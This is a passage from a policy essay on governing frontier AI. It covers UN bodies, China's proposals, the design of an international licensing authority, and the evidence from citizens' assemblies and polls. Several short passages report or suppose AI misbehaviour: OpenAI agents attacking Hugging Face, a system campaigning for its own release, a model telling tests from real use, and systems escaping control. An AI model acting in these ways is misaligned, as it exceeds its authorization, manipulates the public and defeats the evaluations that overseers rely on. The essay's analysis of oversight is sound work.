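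It is unclear whether inspectors could do the same job for AI. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (interview in Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). This objection is strong once a model exists but weaker during large training runs, which are easier to detect. An agency would therefore have to act before or during training, just as many nuclear controls apply before anyone has a bomb.

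### What the United Nations did in 2026

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gathers evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it.

The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). They serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. In their preliminary report, published shortly before the Dialogue met in July, they warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In September, the panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers had noticed unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did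 not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable systems.

The brief appeared about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for an international body. This suggests that a world authority could find competent scientists and use them in time to matter. But the panel can't demand transcripts from a developer or test an unreleased model.

The Dialogue has even less to do with individual systems. Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, and the meeting produced a co-chairs' summary on subjects such as computing power for poorer countries, human rights and the protection of children (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss cooperation and share experience (Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*), so it can't make binding rules or refuse a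 deployment. It will next meet in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first session, which is too slow to keep up with new models.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up a framework by 2027 for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). Four days earlier, Trump had rejected global AI regulation at a summit in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Without American support, the framework could not bind most leading AI developers.

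### China's position

China wants AI to be governed internationally, mainly through the United Nations. In September, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). At the Shenzhen summit in November, Xi asked the United States to coordinate with China on security risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

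China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. When Xi announced it in July, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, had signed the agreement to create it. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organization's priorities are practical cooperation and helping developing countries build up their own AI.

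China's emphasis on sovereignty fits poorly with an authority that could overrule governments. A Chinese official said in November that all countries should develop AI systems according to their own cultures and needs (*China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit*, 2026). In July, China submitted a paper to the UN that state media presented as a call for equal AI sovereignty (Tao and Sun, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, 2026). Neither statement would give an outside body the power to refuse a Chinese system.

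China would find Amodei's coalition even harder to accept. In *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), Xi opposes "placing one country's security over that of others", and China would probably see a plan to deny it chips as doing that.

China and the United States have agreed on smaller steps. At a September summit in Washington, they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The November agreement on military decisions is less certain. Bessent announced it, but *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, includes Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement. Neither step limits what a developer may deploy, but a working incident channel would show whether the two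 governments can share bad news, which any inspection system would require.

### Domination by a few states

Smaller countries have good reason to fear that the United States and China would run an international authority for their own benefit. The two could write the rules together, keep the most capable systems for themselves and call everyone else's too dangerous.

The United States and China already dominate AI. An international authority would give other countries more influence than they have now if its rules also bound those two, but exempting them would make the imbalance worse. Its inspectors would therefore need to be able to enter American and Chinese data centers on the same terms as any others.

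The authority could also require each approval to win a majority of member states that together have a majority of the world's people. Neither the 97 smallest states nor the seven most populous, which have about half the world's population, could then approve anything by themselves. The European Union's governments use a similar double majority for much of their legislation. The United States would probably insist on a veto as a condition of joining, and China would want one too. A veto over approvals would at least favor caution, though each country could use it to hold back the other's companies for commercial reasons.

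### Authoritarian governments in the authority

A universal authority would give dictatorships some control over the world's most powerful technology. They might try to make censorship a condition of approval or use inspections to steal secrets. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the dictatorships' consent would not make the authority more legitimate.

Limiting the authority to a short list of catastrophic risks would address much of the concern about censorship. Careful inspection rules could reduce the risk of theft. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors were stationed outside one of each other's missile plants for 13 years and checked what came out without touring the production lines. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips and measure electricity use without seeing a model's weights, though testing the model would require much closer access.

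Leaving dictatorships out is also risky, because they could then build dangerous systems without any inspection. But their membership does little good unless someone checks their conduct. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s, but the treaty had no inspectors, and the country secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years afterward.

### An authority that no vote could remove

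Voters can replace a government that appoints a bad national regulator, but they could do little about a bad international one, because their government would have only one voice among many. Robert Dahl objected that people who hand power to guardians could take it back only by revolution, and this objection would then apply worldwide. A global citizens' assembly could give people a more direct voice, but governments would still have to grant it power over the authority.

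The usual safeguard against a tyrannical authority is that member states can leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea used that right. But a right to leave also lets a country withdraw as soon as its developers have a system the authority would refuse. If countries could not leave, the authority could hold them to their promises, but they would have no peaceful way to escape its abuses.

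An expiry date would be a better compromise. The authority's mandate could last five years, and a majority of its members could then renew it, change it or let it end. During those five years, no country could leave merely to avoid a refusal. The authority would have to satisfy its members regularly, and citizens of democracies could usually judge their government's position on renewal in at least one national election. A dispute could end the mandate just as systems became most capable, so the treaty could keep the existing limits in force for another year while governments negotiated a replacement.

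## The case for giving the decision to the public

A national regulator or an international authority would answer to the public only through governments. Some people want the public to have a more direct say in whether to deploy AI systems more capable than humans. If Robert Dahl was right that no expert can say how much risk is acceptable, the people who would bear the risk have a strong claim to decide. But someone must first choose how the public will decide. The main options are opinion polls, referendums, elected legislatures and citizens' assemblies.

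### Four ways to consult the public

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which probably explains much of the spread.

Polls like these are good evidence that most Americans don't accept the current pace. But respondents aren't giving or refusing permission, since they answer in a few seconds and know that their answers won't decide anything. People who answer "too fast" also haven't said which systems they would hold back, or what they would give up to slow them. As Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, polls offer only broad indicators of how the public might judge a proposal.

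A referendum can bind a government, even on a technology that has already been built. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a completed nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. They rejected it by about 30,000 votes out of more than three million, and it never opened. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if the vote went against the plant, so some people probably voted against him rather than against nuclear power.

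A referendum comes closer to consent than the other three methods because every voter can say yes or no. But the losing side hasn't consented, and foreigners have no vote. Voters also have little reason to study hundreds of pages of test results, because one vote almost never changes the outcome. The political scientist David Altman warns in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) that campaigners are using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. An AI system could likewise help run the referendum campaign for its own release.

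An elected legislature can pass laws that bind developers, and voters can remove its members. In most countries it is also the body that can give legal force to the other methods. The United States has no national referendum, for example, and would need a constitutional amendment to create a binding one. But people choose a legislator for views on many issues at once, such as taxes and abortion, so election results seldom show what voters think about AI.

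A citizens' assembly can provide the judgment of ordinary people who have studied the evidence, which the other methods usually lack. Jason Brennan's competence principle requires something close to this of a jury. But being chosen by lottery doesn't give the assembly's members authority over anyone else, so the assembly would need a mandate from a law, a treaty or a referendum.

### What would count as public buy-in

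In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence*). More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*).

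*Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) doesn't specify which public has to agree, or how strongly. A commenter in the online discussion of it quoted a poll in which 64 percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until someone proves it safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The poll is good evidence that public support was lacking in 2025, but it is harder to say what would show that the public had agreed.

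If a law lifted the ban once two-thirds of the public approved, a single poll wouldn't be enough to establish that approval. In the five polls of 2026, the share of people concerned about the pace of AI ranged from 55 to 77 percent. If approval varied as much, whoever chose the wording could decide whether the ban ended. People also need to know what they are approving, including the estimated risk. They can't know the estimated risk until scientists broadly agree on it, so the scientific condition has to be met first.

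A reasonable test of public buy-in would require a large majority that lasts for months across several polls, with independent pollsters fixing the wording in advance. A citizens' assembly would study the same question. If the public approved but the assembly turned against the system after studying it, the public's approval would probably depend on not knowing the evidence. If only the assembly approved, there would not yet be public buy-in, however good the assembly's reasons. If both approved, a legislature or a referendum would still have to lift the ban, because polls have no legal effect. Other countries would need a similar test, which would be hard to run where people can't safely criticize their government.

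One objection to requiring public buy-in is that no system could get it, because people often accept a technology only after they have seen it work. A 1969 poll found that most Americans considered test-tube babies contrary to God's will, but soon after the first one was born in 1978, about 60 percent approved of the procedure. A ban on development would prevent people from seeing the technology work. Supporters of the ban can answer that fertility doctors could stop after one bad result, whereas AI developers could not stop a system that had escaped their control. That is a good reason to require buy-in beforehand, though useful systems may be delayed for a long time as a result.

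### Landemore's assembly

The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants the public to control how fast AI advances. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay she wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's founding minister of digital affairs, calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of developers and national governments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

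1. Developers and governments keep racing because each fears that its rivals won't slow down.
2. Each would gain more from a slowdown that everyone joined than from a temporary lead.
3. So what they need is assurance that the others are holding back, and no world power has to force them.
4. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe.
5. Evaluators whom the developers engage, and who apply the developers' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.
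6. So a representative assembly, independent of both companies and governments, should set the pace.

A lottery in proportion to population would give such an assembly a very different membership from that of the United Nations. Of 1,000 seats, about 180 would go to people from India, 170 to people from China and 40 to Americans. The public could also set the pace of AI without slowing all of it. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to vehicles that range from bicycles to rockets. Tang says translation, which people know to be safe, should keep accelerating, and that safe uses should get the computing power that would otherwise go into systems nobody understands.

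The idea of combining local assemblies with a global one goes back to Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, described how a global assembly might help write a constitution for AI, which would state what people want from the technology and what it must never do. The process has three stages:

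- AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want, and produce a draft within months.
- People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as moderators.
- Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the draft. The United Nations would convene it.

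Landemore would prefer to start with in-person meetings but fears there may not be time. The first stage is feasible, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy.

The global assembly's constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite but no court can enforce. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to chips on favorable terms. With only that much force, the assembly could influence a release but couldn't authorize one, because a developer could lawfully ignore it. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council, which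 would also give the public a say in how models behave but not in whether developers may deploy them.

### Whether the argument needs an assembly

Landemore's second premise describes what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the others to stay will stay too. This matches the earlier example of two countries, in which racing alone was worth less than waiting together. But according to Hendrix, President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". If governments believe that, racing alone is worth more to them than a shared slowdown, and assurances that others will slow down won't stop them from racing.

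Even in a stag hunt, trust gets harder as the number of players grows. In the two-country example, waiting was worthwhile if the other country was more than 50 percent likely to wait. With five rivals, any of which could ruin the slowdown, the chance that all five wait must be more than 50 percent. If they decide independently, each must be at least 87 percent likely to wait (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). This supports Landemore's claim that pledges alone are too weak.

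Assurance may also need enforcement. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, compares AI safety pledges to companies' promises about the ozone layer, which achieved little until the Montreal Protocol set a date for ending the use of harmful chemicals. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so it didn't rely on trust alone.

The step from the fifth premise to the conclusion is the weakest. Members of the public can't tell from a training log whether a developer is keeping its promise, so they too would have to rely on evaluators. An assembly could appoint those evaluators and set their thresholds, which would remove the developers' influence over both. But an international inspectorate could do the same. The argument therefore shows that an independent body should check whether developers keep their promises, but not that this body should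 be an assembly.

The better reason to choose an assembly is that somebody has to decide how much delay to accept for more safety, and an assembly's members would have no company to protect or election to win. But it would be hard to keep them independent of governments, because members from a dictatorship might fear punishment for voting against their government's interests.

### Lafont's objection

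The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that an assembly with the power to decide would ask everyone else to defer blindly. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) defines blind deference as deferring to someone without any reason to expect them to make the decision you would have made if you had thought about it with the relevant information. Picking a representative by tossing a coin is blind deference, but voting for a candidate who shares your values is not, even if you know nothing about AI.

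If an assembly of 200 people votes 120 to 80 to allow a system's release, an outsider may have much in common with some members on each side. Lafont concludes that the outsider has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does, and that she should not have to accept the verdict just because the majority reached it.

This is too strong. If 60 percent of the public would approve the release after the same study, a person who doesn't know which side she would join is more likely than not to be in that majority. A random assembly of 200 would also side with the public's majority more than 99 percent of the time, provided that its discussions didn't push members in a direction the public wouldn't have taken. Lafont agrees with the philosopher Robert Goodin that deferring to a majority isn't blind if people do it because majority rule gets them their way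 most often. The same reasoning should apply to deferring to a good sample of the public.

But the reply does not work for people who know their values are unusual, since they can expect to lose. It is also weaker when the public is closely divided. If 52 percent of the public would approve, a majority of the assembly would approve only about 70 percent of the time.

Another reply is that people can always take the assembly's power back. Lafont answers that citizens who could dismiss a dictator would not be governing themselves in the meantime. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) offers a better remedy by pairing the assembly with an elected chamber that checks its work. The public could then follow the argument and press its representatives before anything became law. This could work within a country, but there is no elected world chamber to check a global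 assembly.

Lafont would still use assemblies to inform voters, challenge majorities and put neglected issues before a parliament. But she warns against letting voters follow an assembly's advice in a referendum without examining its reasons. If such voters raised support for a proposal from 65 to 80 percent, the result would exaggerate how many people had actually been persuaded. A referendum used as proof of public buy-in for superintelligence could have the same problem.

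### Who sets the agenda and who answers for mistakes

Whoever writes an assembly's question can strongly influence the answer. If organizers ask what conditions a release must meet, they have already assumed there will be one. They also choose the expert witnesses and the briefing papers, and most experts on frontier models have worked for a developer.

The problem would be worse if developers' own chatbots ran the consultation. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the values of 25 frontier models with those of people surveyed in 88 countries. The models were often more extreme than the average respondent, and sometimes more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. She proposes having several models debate and record their disagreements, and letting human deliberation correct the result. That would help, but she acknowledges that a few companies would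 still control the models.

Independent organizers could also set the agenda. One template in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) has an expert group commission work from existing assemblies, for example by asking a standing climate assembly about AI's environmental effects. This takes control of the agenda away from developers but gives it to experts. Lafont prefers a system where citizens propose topics, an assembly examines them and parliament has to consider those that pass. The Flemish Parliament voted down a bill of this kind. AI that gathers signatures could also make petitions easier to manipulate. Whoever chooses the topic, assembly members should be able to rewrite the question and call their own witnesses.

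Accountability is harder to provide, because an assembly's members have already gone home and cannot be voted out if a system they approved causes a disaster. Defenders can reply that the same is true of juries, and that members who never face reelection have no donors to please. But a jury's mistake affects one case, and a higher court can often correct it. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes the research on AI and democracy for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation, and proposes studying enduring publics instead. Lasting groups such as unions and patients' associations can at least keep pressing for a correction after an assembly has dissolved.

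A legislature could take responsibility by voting on each recommendation within a fixed time, so voters would know whom to blame. An assembly independent of governments, as Landemore wants, would be harder for a government to capture, but voters could not punish anyone for its errors.

### Which question to ask

The question of how much risk is acceptable suits a citizens' assembly best, because it depends mainly on values and doesn't come up with every release. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this question and that their slowness is an advantage in answering it.

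Suppose the members must choose between a one in 10,000 and a one in a million chance each year that AI kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the larger risk means an average of 800,000 deaths a year, and the smaller one 8,000. Traffic kills more than 800,000 people a year, but someone who accepts that risk may still refuse one that could leave no survivors. The wording could sway the members, as it did in the flu experiment that Dahl cited, so the organizers should present each option in several ways.

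An assembly of members of the public can help set the conditions for releasing a highly capable AI system. It can decide whether the developer may publish the system's weights, whether outsiders must test it first, and who should compensate the victims of an accident. Specialists have to work out what the tests can prove. For example, to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of an escape is below one in 10,000 per use, examiners would need about 30,000 independent trials that resemble real use, all without an escape. Even that result would be unreliable if the model could distinguish tests from real use. If a condition is impossible to verify, the specialists should tell the assembly and let it choose between refusing the release and accepting weaker evidence.

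An assembly is usually the wrong body to decide whether a particular model may be released. Some of the evidence, such as instructions for getting around a safeguard, may be too dangerous to show to hundreds of people. If each assembly needed four months, the 30 releases a year in the earlier example would require ten assemblies sitting at once. A company worth a trillion dollars could also lobby the few hundred members of each assembly.

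Supporters can point out that juries decide difficult medical and patent cases. But juries usually judge past events, after lawyers for both sides have presented evidence. An assembly would have to predict how a new system will behave, using evidence that comes mostly from the developer.

Emergencies leave even less time for public deliberation. Xiyue proposes that assemblies set limits on emergency action in advance and review afterward whether officials respected them. An assembly could not have studied Claude Fable 5 properly in the 18 days it was under export controls. But it could have decided beforehand what kind of danger justifies a recall, and it could still judge whether that danger existed in June.

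The case for having an assembly decide on a particular system is strongest when a release would be exceptional and irreversible, such as publishing the weights of the first system more capable than humans. That decision would come up once rather than thirty times a year, so the members could spend months on it. Examiners would first report what they had found and what they could not rule out, and the assembly would decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

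## What citizens' assemblies have shown

Governments have asked citizens' assemblies hard questions, such as whether to allow abortion and how to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but never whether to deploy an AI system. Several organizations have held smaller exercises on AI. Together, these cases are the best available evidence on how well an assembly would handle a deployment decision.

### From the lottery to the vote

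Most of the comparative data comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Its database covers 733 deliberative processes in 34 countries between 1979 and 2023, according to the OECD's *Innovative public participation*. Most were much smaller than a citizens' assembly. When Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, sorted the cases up to late 2019, she counted only six full assemblies, all in Canada and Ireland. An assembly usually works like this:

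1. Organizers send invitations to a random sample of the population, often 10,000 to 20,000 letters.
2. They hold a second random draw among the people who accept, so that the members match the population in age, gender, place of residence, and income or education.
3. The members spend several weekends learning about the subject. Experts and interest groups present their views and answer questions.
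4. The members discuss the options in small groups, with trained facilitators, and draft recommendations.
5. They vote, usually by simple majority, and publish a report. The government then responds.

The cost figures below come from Česnulaitytė, in *Key trends*.

| | Average number of members | Days of meetings | Weeks from first to last meeting | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 | €1.82 million |
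| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 | €67,000 |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Less than 1 | No data |

Time would be a bigger obstacle than money to using assemblies for AI, because each assembly would take almost a year. In the earlier example of five developers releasing 30 models a year, a full assembly for each model would cost about €55 million in total, which the developers could easily pay.

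The subject may also be unsuitable for a citizens' assembly. In a checklist reproduced by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, the Kettering Foundation, an American research institute, advises against public deliberation on issues that are solely technical, need only a yes or no, or require an immediate response. A decision about whether to deploy one model can come close to meeting all three criteria.

### British Columbia's voting system

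British Columbia gave its assembly an unusually direct route to changing the law. In 2001 the province's opposition won 42 percent of the vote but only two of 79 seats. The new premier, Gordon Campbell, had promised an assembly to review the voting system, and the legislature unanimously approved one on April 30, 2003. The members could consider only how votes turn into seats, but according to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, any change they recommended would go to a referendum without passing through the government.

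The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) describes how the 160 members and their chair spent six weekends between January and March 2004 studying electoral systems, then held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. In the autumn they designed two alternative systems in detail. On October 23 they chose the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates, over a mixed system by 123 votes to 31. The next day they voted 146 to 7 to recommend it to the public. Only one member resigned during the process, which had a public budget of C$5.5 million, according to Participedia, a database of such projects.

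The referendum took place on May 17, 2005. Ratner explains in *The BC Citizens' Assembly* that the proposal needed 60 percent of the vote. It got 57.7 percent, so the province kept its old system. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39 percent.

The members mastered a technical subject and agreed on a detailed design. But 95 percent of them supported the proposal in their final vote, compared with 58 percent of voters. Studying the subject may have changed the members' minds, or people who disliked the old system may have been more eager to join. Either way, an assembly's near-unanimous vote is poor evidence that the public agrees.

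### Ireland's abortion law

Ireland's constitution had protected "the right to life of the unborn" since 1983, and politicians had long avoided reopening the question. In July 2016, the Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, to consider abortion and four other subjects. A polling company recruited the members. The assembly could only advise, because changing the constitution requires a referendum.

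The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision. In secret ballots, 87 percent voted against keeping the constitutional provision unchanged, and 64 percent said abortion should be lawful for any reason, at least early in pregnancy.

A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations for several months and proposed allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The government adopted that limit and called a referendum. On May 25, 2018, 66.4 percent of voters approved the change. The amendment became law in September, and abortion services began in January 2019.

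Ireland's assembly on abortion is the best example of an assembly helping a country to settle a moral question. Its members' views were also much closer to the voters' than those of British Columbia's members. It is less clear how much the assembly changed the outcome. In a broadcaster's exit poll, about three quarters of voters said they hadn't changed their minds in the previous five years, so the assembly probably did more to convince politicians that they could win a referendum than to convince the public. The same members also studied climate change, the aging population, referendums and fixed-term parliaments, and none of that work led to a constitutional amendment.

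### France's climate convention

France's convention grew out of the Yellow Vest protests, which began in 2018 over a fuel tax. In April 2019, President Emmanuel Macron announced that 150 citizens would propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

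The members met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, interrupted by strikes and the pandemic. Lawyers helped them turn their ideas into draft legislation. They adopted 149 proposals, and Macron accepted all but three.

The government and parliament then weakened many of the other proposals. The members wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the resulting Climate and Resilience Act, which became law in August 2021, set the limit at two and a half. Parliament's two chambers couldn't agree on a text to add climate protection to the constitution, so a planned referendum never happened. When the members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

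Macron's promise caused much of the disappointment. A president can't commit parliament to pass proposals unchanged, and voters would have had reason to object if he could. British Columbia's government promised only a referendum, and it held one.

| | British Columbia | Ireland | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which voting system to use | Whether to change the constitutional ban on abortion | How to cut emissions fairly |
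| Official start | April 2003 | July 2016 | April 2019 |
| Members' main vote | October 2004 | April 2017 | June 2020 |
| Result | Referendum fell short in May 2005 | Constitution amended in September 2018 | Weakened proposals became law in August 2021 |
| Months from start to result | 25 | 26 | 28 |

Governments' wider record looks better. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found follow-up data for 55 cases. Public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 percent of those cases and none in 11 percent. But the 55 cases were fewer than a fifth of those in the database at the time, and a government that ignores an assembly has little reason to publish a progress report. Many cases also concerned local matters such as town planning, where a recommendation threatens fewer powerful interests than a refusal to deploy a frontier model would.

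### Assemblies and polls on AI

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists their 20 proposals, which include a new federal office for AI, an independent audit body and a label for human-made works. The residents also wanted to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

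In a survey beforehand, the EPFL AI Center had asked 734 people who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, which is close to asking who should authorize it. The Swiss government was chosen by 31 percent, independent bodies by 17 percent, the European Union by 8 percent, international organizations by 7 percent and technology companies by only 6 percent. Another 27 percent didn't know. Only about a tenth of the people invited had answered the survey.

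Snohomish County, near Seattle, held an assembly in 2026 on how the county government should use AI. Organizers had announced 40 members, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reported 29. Each member was paid $500 to meet over three weekends. A recommendation needed 80 percent of the vote to pass, and 35 did, including a rule that humans must always make final decisions. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, failed with 79 percent, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

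The Snohomish members also discussed how much error to allow in an AI system, a question much like the one a licensing body would face. One group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 percent of the time, while others wanted a limit closer to 5 percent. People without technical training could understand this choice and argue about it. The members recommended that a permanent board of technical experts, residents and county employees classify systems by risk, rather than trying to judge each system themselves.

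Stanford University held a national deliberative poll on AI policy in October 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help decide, for example, who gets a job or an apartment. The law doesn't deal with generative AI, so the poll provides little evidence about frontier models.

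None of these organizers asked people to permit or refuse a particular AI system. Snohomish County was already using several, including one that suggests questions to 911 operators. One member asked, with an expletive, "Why are we here if they're already using this?"

The closest precedent is a South Korean decision about nuclear power. In June 2017, the government decided to suspend work on two partly built reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, and promised to follow the verdict of a citizens' panel. After about a month of study and a three-day meeting in October, 59.5 percent of the panel's 471 members voted to finish the reactors, and the government resumed construction.

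The Korean case shows that a panel drawn from the public can decide yes or no on a specific technology, and that a government may follow its decision even when the president campaigned on the opposite policy. But engineers had already examined whether the reactor design was safe, and the nuclear regulator had approved construction in 2016, so the panel had to decide only whether the country wanted the reactors. No regulator has completed a similar safety review and approval for an AI system more capable than humans.

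### Consultations that companies paid for

In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of getting public input on AI. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes one team's project. About 1,000 people took part, mostly online, by voting on short statements and adding their own. The team recruited them through social media, newsletters and professional contacts rather than by lottery. In the main international group, 52 percent lived in Britain and 52 percent worked in or around AI.

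It is easier to agree that AI should be transparent than to agree on what a particular system may do. In the discussion of general priorities, at least 70 percent of voters took the same side on 307 of 389 statements. A group of young people then discussed whether an AI system's answers about subjects such as women's rights should vary from country to country, and reached that level of agreement on only 2 of 51 statements. A Taiwanese group reached it on 43 of 75 statements about much the same subject, so the difference may partly reflect who took part.

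Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot did not end in a firm decision. They sent the results to OpenAI, which was free to ignore them.

Meta has used better samples. Its 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 people in control groups. An earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, according to *Navigating the Future of AI*, from Stanford's democracy research center, CDDRL. Participants were asked how products should behave, such as how humanlike a chatbot may be, but Meta kept the decision about whether to release them.

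In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in a joint forum in which six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks but wary of them in medicine and finance, unless there were safeguards such as requiring the user's approval. Academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing materials. A senior executive at Cohere, one of the companies, said the results underscored "the importance of our key focus areas", though the results were advisory and each company could interpret them for itself.

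### What members learn and how their opinions change

Deliberative polls provide the strongest evidence on competence, because organizers survey the same people before and after they study an issue and usually compare them with a control group. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). After participants in that poll studied crime, the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight it fell from 57 to 38 percent.

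Control groups matter because opinions can also shift with the news. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarizes a poll about governments' use of AI to place refugees, assign people to welfare-to-work programs and decide on parole. The poll had a control group, and participants became more supportive after learning about these uses. The Swiss members also came to see AI more favorably, but the EPFL AI Center reports no control group, so something other than the assembly could have caused the change.

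Small groups limit what such a comparison can detect. Suppose about half of each national group in Stanford's 2025 poll agreed with a proposal. The shares agreeing afterward would have to differ by more than about 9 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, or about 18 points for the Colorado groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but a poll of this size can still miss modest effects.

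Comparing participants with a control group can show that deliberation changed their opinions, but not that the new opinions are better. People who grow more favorable to AI after hearing from experts may have lost some groundless fears or adopted the experts' enthusiasm. Participants usually do better on factual quizzes after deliberating, but there is no equivalent test for whether a one in 10,000 risk of disaster is acceptable. The evidence therefore supports the claim that ordinary people can learn enough to discuss AI policy seriously, but it doesn't show that they could spot a flaw in a safety evaluation that specialists had missed.

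### Who agrees to take part

A lottery makes the list of invitees random, but the people who accept are not a random sample of the population. The technical volume of *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) and the EPFL AI Center's report both give unusually complete figures on this.

| | British Columbia | French-speaking Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 23,034 | 7,000 |
| Replies | 1,715 (7.4%) | 734 (10.5%) |
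| Still willing after learning more | 964 (4.2%) | 177 (2.5%) |
| Members drawn | 158 | 40 |

In British Columbia, the "still willing" row counts people who came to a selection meeting. People over 70 made up 14 percent of the adult population but only 7 percent of those who replied. The first draw also selected so few Indigenous people that the chair asked the government for permission to add two members.

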